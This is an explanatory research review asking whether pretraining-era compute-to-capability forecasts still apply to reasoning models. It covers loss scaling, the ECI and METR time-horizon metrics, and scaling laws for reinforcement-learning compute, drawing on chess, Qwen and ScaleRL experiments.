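# Do compute-to-capability relationships from the pretraining era hold for reasoning models?

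## What did forecasts built on pretraining assume, and what did reasoning models change?

Compute-based forecasting predicts what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do from their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, get better at predicting text when developers train them with more compute, and a short formula fits the size of the improvement well. Forecasters started from this formula, then estimated how better text prediction would raise test scores and when models would reach those scores.

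Nearly all the data behind those steps came from models whose developers spent most of their training compute on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that has also gone through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, and that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The older formulas don't account for the compute used by the extra training or by the long chains of thought.

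### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

The best-established link in the chain runs from compute to loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the Chinchilla fit of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides a growing compute budget sensibly between N and D, the removable part of the loss falls as a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same fraction.

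Policymakers and investors can learn very little from loss, so forecasts next relate it to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Because a score cannot go below zero or above 100%, it tends to follow a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This S-shaped curve stays flat while the questions are too hard, climbs steeply, then flattens again near the top. The flat ends make any single benchmark poorly suited to long forecasts, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach the upper one within years or even months of their release. Forecasters wanted scales without a ceiling, and two have become standard.

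### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research institute Epoch AI and borrows its method from school testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions together, which allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams, as long as the exams overlap enough. In the ECI the pupils are AI models and the exams are benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is itself a sigmoid:

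expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, and Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

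The index calculation uses neither release dates nor compute. The near-straight line that the leading models' scores follow over time is therefore a finding about the models, though its straightness also depends on the choice of formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

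Reasoning models added another complication because the same model scores differently depending on how long it is allowed to think. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose paper set out an earlier version of the method, therefore list entries such as "GPT-5-high" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)". An index value now applies to a model with a particular thinking budget.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability in human working time. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) bases this measure on 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a trading simulator with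 custom graphics-chip code, takes eight hours.

They first paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Then they ran each AI about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, t is the human time for the task, and the horizon h is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. They plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially. The fitted horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. Extended forward, the line reached tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

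The name "time horizon" misleads people because it refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, so its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

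Individual time horizon values are also rough. METR's note on limitations (2026) reports 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an error range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's post on Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, but only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer have measured human times. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

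METR's curve may also be an uneven measure of progress. It assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from the data, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters here because the leading models crossed that range in the same period that reasoning models arrived. On the newer task suite, GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, two years later, was 60 minutes.

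### What a tenfold increase in compute was supposed to buy

With these pieces a forecaster can walk the whole chain. Ho, Denain and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by a straight line in the logarithm, C = k·log F + b, and relate the time horizon in turn to capability by

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Their capability scale uses smaller numbers than the published ECI, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 180 minutes, between METR's older estimate of 138 minutes and its newer one of 214.

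With k estimated at 0.168, ten times the training compute adds 0.39 units of capability, which multiplies the time horizon by a little over four. The frontier moved at 0.55 units a year, so that gain equals about eight months of progress. The estimate is uncertain because the three model families used to calculate k gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the multiplier anywhere between three and five and a half. All three families were generations of Meta's LLaMA, from LLaMA to LLaMA 3.1, and none was a reasoning model.

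### Effective compute, the common currency

Models improve with more compute, but also as researchers find training methods that reach the same performance with less. Forecasters combine the two into a single quantity called effective compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if new algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance each year, effective compute doubles every 12 months, even on unchanged hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the idea precise for language models by letting N and D in the loss formula grow exponentially with the calendar year. Across about 230 models, they found that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

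Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the largest training run in a single unit, effective compute, which is software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them by dividing the required increase in effective compute, the "effective FLOP gap", by its growth rate. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), with anything from one to eight plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, closing it would take eight years. When his simulation let AI speed up AI research and varied the uncertain inputs, the median fell to three years. The economic model *GATE* (2025) also uses a function from effective compute to the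 share of labour tasks that AI can automate.

This convenience depends on limiting assumptions, which Davidson stated openly. His framework treats every algorithmic advance as a multiplier on compute. It assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging the current approach, without a new algorithmic paradigm, and it has no separate input for data or for the environments in which a model practises. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used an even narrower scope, measuring only pretraining and excluding "post-training enhancements" such as chain-of-thought prompting and better fine-tuning. The next large gains came from areas close to the limits of what each analysis covered.

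### How developers make a reasoning model

OpenAI did not publish its training recipe for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one for its R1 model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the clearest documentation available.

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning itself, although the model earned a reward for putting it between the right tags. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16 and adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which produced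 more than five million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable reasoning traces before RL. After RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again, on data that included its own successful answers, and then ran a second round of RL that added general requests to the verifiable tasks (those whose answers a program can check). The main stages are pretraining, fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and RL on verifiable tasks.

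During R1-Zero's RL training, the model's answers grew longer without anyone asking for it. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. A plot of accuracy against RL steps therefore combines the effects of more training and longer answers, and the plot alone can't show how much each contributed.

### The two curves in the o1 announcement

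OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale in two charts. Accuracy rose with the compute used for RL in one chart and with inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers, in the other. Within each chart, every doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. These trends must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The charts also omit absolute quantities of compute, so they show the shape of each relationship but not how much RL compute would match a given amount of inference compute.

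Some readers confused pretraining compute with reinforcement learning compute from the start. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took the left chart to show the old pretraining paradigm at work, but OpenAI had written "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

The scores in the announcement show the effect of using more compute at inference. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function. The increase from 74% to 93% required no further training of o1 itself. The gains over GPT-4o varied by task. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores rose from 88.0% to 92.3%, though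 there was less room for improvement. On some natural-language tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o.

### One input becomes three

In the pretraining era, forecasters could model performance as a function of training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. For reasoning models, they need separate variables for at least pretraining compute, RL compute and inference compute.

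The effects of pretraining, RL and inference compute seem to interact rather than simply add up, which makes the forecasts harder to fix. According to Epoch AI's primer on reasoning models, models like the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think longer, and RL is what made long chains of thought useful. The value of inference compute therefore depends on how much RL came before it. RL in turn relies on the broad knowledge gained in pretraining and works best where answers are easy to check, so the choice of practice tasks also matters, and a count of operations doesn't capture it. *GATE* tries to keep a single measure of compute by adding an allowance for inference scaling to the largest training run. That works only as long as a given amount of inference compute keeps substituting for the same amount of training compute.

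When new inputs such as RL arrive, an old relationship of the form C = k·log F + b may hold with the same k and b. The relationship between compute and pretraining loss is the natural candidate, since RL comes after the pretraining run and doesn't affect it. Alternatively, b may jump once while k stays the same. At k = 0.168, a jump of 0.3 units has the same effect as using about six times the compute, at every scale. Earlier forecasts are then too low by a constant amount, and effective compute can include the change as one more software multiplier.

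If the slope k changes, the forecast's error grows as compute increases. No single effective-compute multiplier can capture that change, because the size of the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress could alter k, and say they lacked the data to test it. The remaining possibility is that training compute no longer determines the output at all. Two models with the same F then get very different results because one had more RL or generates more reasoning tokens, and a line fitted to such results mostly reflects which models happened to be in the sample.

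A shift in level is hard to tell apart from a change in slope in practice, because developers adopted reasoning training at different times and started with small RL budgets that they later raised. While a one-time gain is spreading through the industry over a year or two, it looks just like a steeper trend line.

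## Does pretraining loss still predict what a model can do after reinforcement learning?

The formula linking compute to pretraining loss still applies to reasoning models, but the relationship between that loss and ability is less certain. RL multiplied R1-Zero's AIME score by five, even though the pretraining loss of its base model was already fixed. A curve that predicts pretrained models' scores from their loss must therefore give the wrong score for at least some reasoning models. Loss could still be useful if it predicts which models will do better after RL, or how much better.

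### What loss could predict before reasoning models

The best evidence that pretraining loss predicts test performance came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and mix of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored similarly, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less.

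On four of the datasets, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb. Loss predicted the improvement well from that point on, but a forecaster who had seen only models with higher losses would have had no sign that it was coming.

Du and colleagues prompted their models without fine-tuning them, so their result doesn't cover the later training stages that matter most for reasoning models. They warned that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. They also cited earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss scored differently after fine-tuning. Loss also depends on the tokenizer and the text, so the raw losses of two companies' models aren't directly comparable.

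In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found the link between loss and performance on multiple-choice tests unreliable even for ordinary pretrained models. They first measured the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which is closely related to loss. On the ARC Challenge science test, this measure had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other answer options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as simply right or wrong.

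Loss can't fully predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions because loss depends little on how probability moves among the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises the probability of a plausible wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but its answer has changed from right to wrong.

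In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, or showed no clear trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Models pretrained on the web corpus RedPajama seemed to reach good scores on CoQA, a question-answering test, sooner than models pretrained on C4, another web corpus. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web text. They used results from only two earlier projects and acknowledge that better methods may make the predictions more stable.

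These findings are consistent with those of Du and colleagues, who held fixed many of the factors that disrupt the relationship in other studies. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the study behind those 46 tasks found clearer trends when it averaged results across dozens of benchmarks. So before reasoning models, loss predicted average performance well among similarly built models, but predicted performance on many individual tasks poorly.

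### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Testing whether pretraining loss still predicts what a model can do after RL requires many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL. Training that many large language models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They wrote each game as a sequence of moves, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in games between people on the website Lichess.

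The next stage was fine-tuning on wordless reasoning traces. Each trace listed several ways the game might continue, followed by the moves the model should choose. The final stage was RL on chess puzzles, where a model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran this stage from 36 pretrained checkpoints, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

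They measured pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Within each run, pass@1 rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, although the line would eventually bend into an S-curve in longer runs. Its slope and its height at a chosen amount of RL compute describe each line.

Pretraining loss predicted the height very well. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 (ignoring the minus sign) at 10^16 operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10^20. The slope depended more on how much text the model had seen. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one formula:

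R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, set at 10^20 operations.

The first term, f(L), gives the score of a model that has received exactly the reference amount of RL, because the bracket is then zero. The fitted version is approximately

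f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.9 × L)

The part of the score that depends on loss doubles each time loss falls by about 0.054.

The second term adjusts the score for the amount of RL. The function g(N, T) is the gain from multiplying RL compute by ten, and it rises with the logarithms of both N and T. The team refitted the law several times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, multiplying pretraining tokens by ten increased the gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while multiplying parameters by ten increased it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

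### The ordering survives, the level moves

Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve from loss to score for the same models before RL, which shows how far RL shifts the relationship. For a model with a loss of 0.55, their two formulas give a pass@1 of about 6% before RL and 14% after 10^20 operations of RL. For a model with a loss of 0.50, the figures are 10% and 24%. The model with the lower loss scores higher both before and after RL. But a forecaster who used the pre-RL curve to infer loss from the 14% score would get about 0.47 instead of 0.55.

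Forecasting a reasoning model's score therefore requires both its pretraining loss and the amount of RL compute. Loss alone can rank models that have had similar RL, but it can't predict their scores or reliably rank models that have had very different amounts of RL. For example, the same formulas give the model with a loss of 0.55 a higher score after RL than the model with a loss of 0.50 has before RL.

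RL made loss a more accurate predictor in this experiment. Loss accounted for about 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% at the reference amount of RL compute. Part of the improvement may come from a flaw in fine-tuning. The team meant to adjust the models to handle longer sequences but didn't, which hurt the smaller models most. RL may have repaired some of that damage.

The law also qualifies the finding that models with equal loss perform equally well whatever their size. A small model trained on many tokens and a large model trained on fewer can reach the same loss. According to the formula, they score the same at C_ref, but their scores change at different rates as RL compute rises, because g depends more on tokens than on parameters. If the models differ tenfold in size and in tokens, the rates differ by only about a percentage point per tenfold increase in RL compute, so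 this matters much less than the shift in level.

The researchers also tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they also had to predict the loss from model size and token count. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models, the error for those models rose to 4.8 points, which is a better indication of the error to expect for models larger than any in the data.

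The law is much better at predicting which model will score higher than at predicting how quickly a particular model will improve. When the team also predicted the loss, a flat line at the run's average score would have fitted the typical run better than the law did. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs were nearly flat, so even an error of two or three points looks large beside their small gains.

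### How much compute should go to RL?

Shen and colleagues used the same law to compare hypothetical ways of dividing a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, with the larger models being the best choice at larger total budgets. Predicted scores barely changed near the best split, so these percentages are approximate, but the upward trend held across the nearly equivalent plans.

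If every developer used the best split between pretraining and RL for its budget, total training compute would determine both the loss and the amount of RL, and forecasters could again predict scores from total compute alone. The early reasoning models don't fit that description. Their RL budgets were small but growing, so their scores could rise quickly while their total compute stayed almost the same.

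### From chess to mathematics

The law probably looks cleaner in chess than it would in ordinary language, because a program can check every move exactly and the models don't need to know about the world or write fluently. Shen and colleagues say that their fitted numbers are not predictions for language models. Even within chess, the relationship between pretraining and the RL slope weakened on easy puzzles, where the best models were approaching the maximum score.

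A smaller check in mathematics used a language model of about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens, about 70% of them from a mathematical web corpus. Fourteen checkpoints saved during pretraining each went through fine-tuning on worked solutions and RL on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and those that had seen more tokens improved faster during RL.

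This supports the chess result but can't separate the two terms of the law, because all the checkpoints came from one model and its loss fell as the token count rose. Either change could explain the higher scores or the faster improvement. The check also covered only mathematics, where, as in chess, a program can verify the answers.

Evidence from much larger models comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied RL to the Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure of failure was the share of 500 new problems that a model got wrong. They call this share "test loss", but it has nothing to do with the pretraining loss discussed above. It followed the formula

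log(failure rate) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N)

Here C is RL compute, E(N) sets the starting level for a model of size N, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, for example, ten times the RL compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth. Larger models had higher values of k, but the increase slowed according to

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the limit that k approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the model size at which efficiency is half of K_max. The gains became noticeably smaller above 32 billion parameters. At the start of training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one for the same total compute, because each of its steps used less compute, so it could take more steps.

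Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at about 50% accuracy, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. Size alone therefore can't predict a model's score after RL, even when the shape of the improvement is similar.

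The study didn't measure pretraining loss, so it can't directly confirm the chess law. It does support the idea that a better starting model gains more from RL, in models up to 100 times the size of the largest chess models trained with RL. It also suggests that this advantage has a limit, whereas in the chess law g keeps rising with the logarithm of model size. Training on mathematics barely improved scores in code generation or science, and larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles.

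### Does RL add ability or only bring it out?

All these laws concern a model's success on a single attempt. Many researchers also use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. RL could greatly raise the single-attempt success rate by making a rare solution common, without giving the model any solution it lacked before.

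*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that RL mostly makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. It compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

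A model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved seven problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. One case was ambiguous, but for five of the other six, the model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, because the code has to pass a set of tests.

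They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but reduces the range of problems it can solve at all. They limited this claim to current methods and thought larger-scale RL might do more. Some of the training runs they examined were short. One programming model had 832 steps of RL, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

Other researchers disagree with Yue and colleagues. Shen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yuan and others in which RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones, and work by Sun and others that found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. The title of a 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, also contradicts Yue and colleagues.

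The chess experiment gives some support to both sides. RL raised pass@1 in all the runs, but pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. Only the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, improved sharply on pass@16 early in RL. The larger models' results agree with Yue and colleagues' finding that RL helps a model much less when it has many attempts.

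In chess, Shen and colleagues could also see how RL changed the probability of every legal move. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, it would consistently make likely moves more likely and unlikely ones less likely. They tested this in a 50-million-parameter model by raising all the earlier probabilities to a common power and rescaling them. After 750 steps of RL, this rule accounted for only about 17% of the overall change.

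On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves the model already favoured more likely. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move that had a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also made wrong moves more likely on many of the hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@1 could rise while pass@16 hardly changed.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a correct move has a probability of 3% before RL and becomes the model's first choice afterwards. Shen and colleagues would count this as a discovery. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model could already find the move, because a 3% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Solutions that the original model would almost never produce are harder for the sharpening view to explain, but the chess categories don't separate them from moves at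 3%.

For forecasting, the difference matters most when developers use much more RL than in these experiments. If RL only brings out existing solutions, the pretrained model's success rate over many attempts limits what it can achieve in one attempt after RL. More RL would then bring the model closer to that limit, which forecasters could estimate in advance because loss should predict it well. In the chess models, before RL, loss accounted for 77% of the variation in pass@1 and 89% of the variation in pass@16. Only the 20-million-parameter models had RL runs long enough to estimate a final score. Those estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and closely followed pretraining loss.

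If RL can add new abilities, more RL compute or different practice tasks may raise the ceiling. Two models with the same pretraining loss could then differ widely in ability after RL, and the relationship from shorter RL runs would not predict the difference. The chess runs can't rule this out, because they all used the same kind of puzzle and training method. Their close fit between loss and score applies to RL budgets of up to about 10^20 operations, and extending it to much larger budgets assumes that the sharpening view is right.

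## How do returns to reinforcement-learning compute compare with returns to pretraining?

Returns to RL compute seem to shrink sooner than returns to pretraining compute, but researchers have measured them over a much narrower range. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the pretraining power law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so developers can train small models and predict the loss of a very large one. The main tests of RL curves on language models extrapolate by a factor of two or three. Wider comparisons rely on a few charts from OpenAI.

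### Why the power law gave way to a sigmoid

A power law for a test score would have the form

R(C) = A − D/C^B

where R is the score, C is RL compute, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and D and B are constants. At small values of C the formula gives scores below zero, so researchers have to throw away the early part of a run before fitting it. RL runs don't have many points to spare. The largest fit in the main study of the subject had only about 75.

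That study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They replaced the power law with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the score at the start of RL, and A is again the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula approaches the power law above, so the two differ mainly in the early and middle parts of a run.

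The choice between a power law and a sigmoid greatly affects predictions. When the team fitted a power law to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 from both starting points, and the run leveled off at about 0.65.

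The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and the average share of correct answers became one point on the curve.

### One curve worked by hand

For the settings of the largest run, Khatri and colleagues report A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. Their table of fitted values leaves out R0, so suppose that the model started at 0.30. At 100,000 GPU-hours the calculation goes:

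- C_mid/C = 10,909/100,000 = 0.109
- 0.109^1.70 = 0.023
- 1/(1 + 0.023) = 0.977
- R = 0.30 + 0.345 × 0.977 = 0.637

At 100,000 GPU-hours, the model has made almost 98% of the gain it will ever make, whatever the value of R0. The same calculation gives 0.46 at 10,000 GPU-hours and 0.645 at a million, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours adds about 18 percentage points, while the next tenfold increase adds less than one.

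### How far the curve reaches, and what moves its ceiling

To test the sigmoid, the team fitted it to the first part of a run and then let the run continue. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted up to 16,000 and trained to 45,000. In a series of smaller experiments, they fitted up to 8,000 and trained to 16,000. The scores stayed close to the predicted curves in every test, including the Scout run, which went furthest beyond its fit, to 2.8 times the compute used for it.

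However, the curve describes one training recipe, and recipes have different ceilings. In an early version of the team's method, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the 0.09 gain is too large to be noise. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, and others became unstable, as the team's version of DeepSeek's recipe did after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

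Even within the best recipe, which Khatri and colleagues call ScaleRL, the ceiling (A) depended on the settings. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised A from 0.61 to 0.645, but also raised C_mid from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. An early comparison of the two runs would therefore have favored the one with the lower ceiling. For Llama 4 Scout, the ceiling was 0.71.

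These plateaus and the pretraining power law describe different conditions, so comparing them doesn't show that returns level off in RL but not in pretraining. The sigmoid holds the model and the practice problems fixed, and more compute means more passes through the same problems. Pretraining also flattens under comparable conditions. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model of fixed size N can't fall below E + A/N^α, however much text it is trained on. The long straight line comes from increasing the model size and the data together.

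For RL on large language models, the closest equivalent is the law that Tan and colleagues fitted to the Qwen2.5 family. It covers model size and RL compute, but it is limited to mathematics and omits pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues name a law covering pretraining compute, model size and RL data as the natural next step. The joint law for chess is a small-scale attempt at such a law.

There is some encouraging evidence from outside language modelling. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, using larger models at larger compute budgets and choosing the best size for each. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often one agent outscored another on the same set of game levels. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute,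 and the fitted line predicted ratings at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. Ordinary game scores did not extrapolate well, so some of the apparent irregularity in returns to RL may come from the choice of measure.

These agents were tiny compared with language models, and the largest run used 10^19 operations. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, the best model size moved in the wrong direction over part of the range, even though the overall trend looked regular.

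### The straight-line approximation

Few developers can afford to train until the score levels off, and the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Several research teams in 2026 therefore used a simpler formula:

R(C) = R0 + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

B_lin is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Meta reported growth of this kind for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Both pass@1 and pass@16 rose steadily with the logarithm of RL steps. Those scores came from the problems the model was training on, so they are weak evidence about performance on new problems.

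Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the sigmoid in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total GPU-hours.

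Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps well, accounting for roughly 85% to 99% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. After that, predictions stayed reliable for mathematics but were more erratic for coding and planning. Neither formula was more accurate overall. Scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Scores for the model also trained on coding began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

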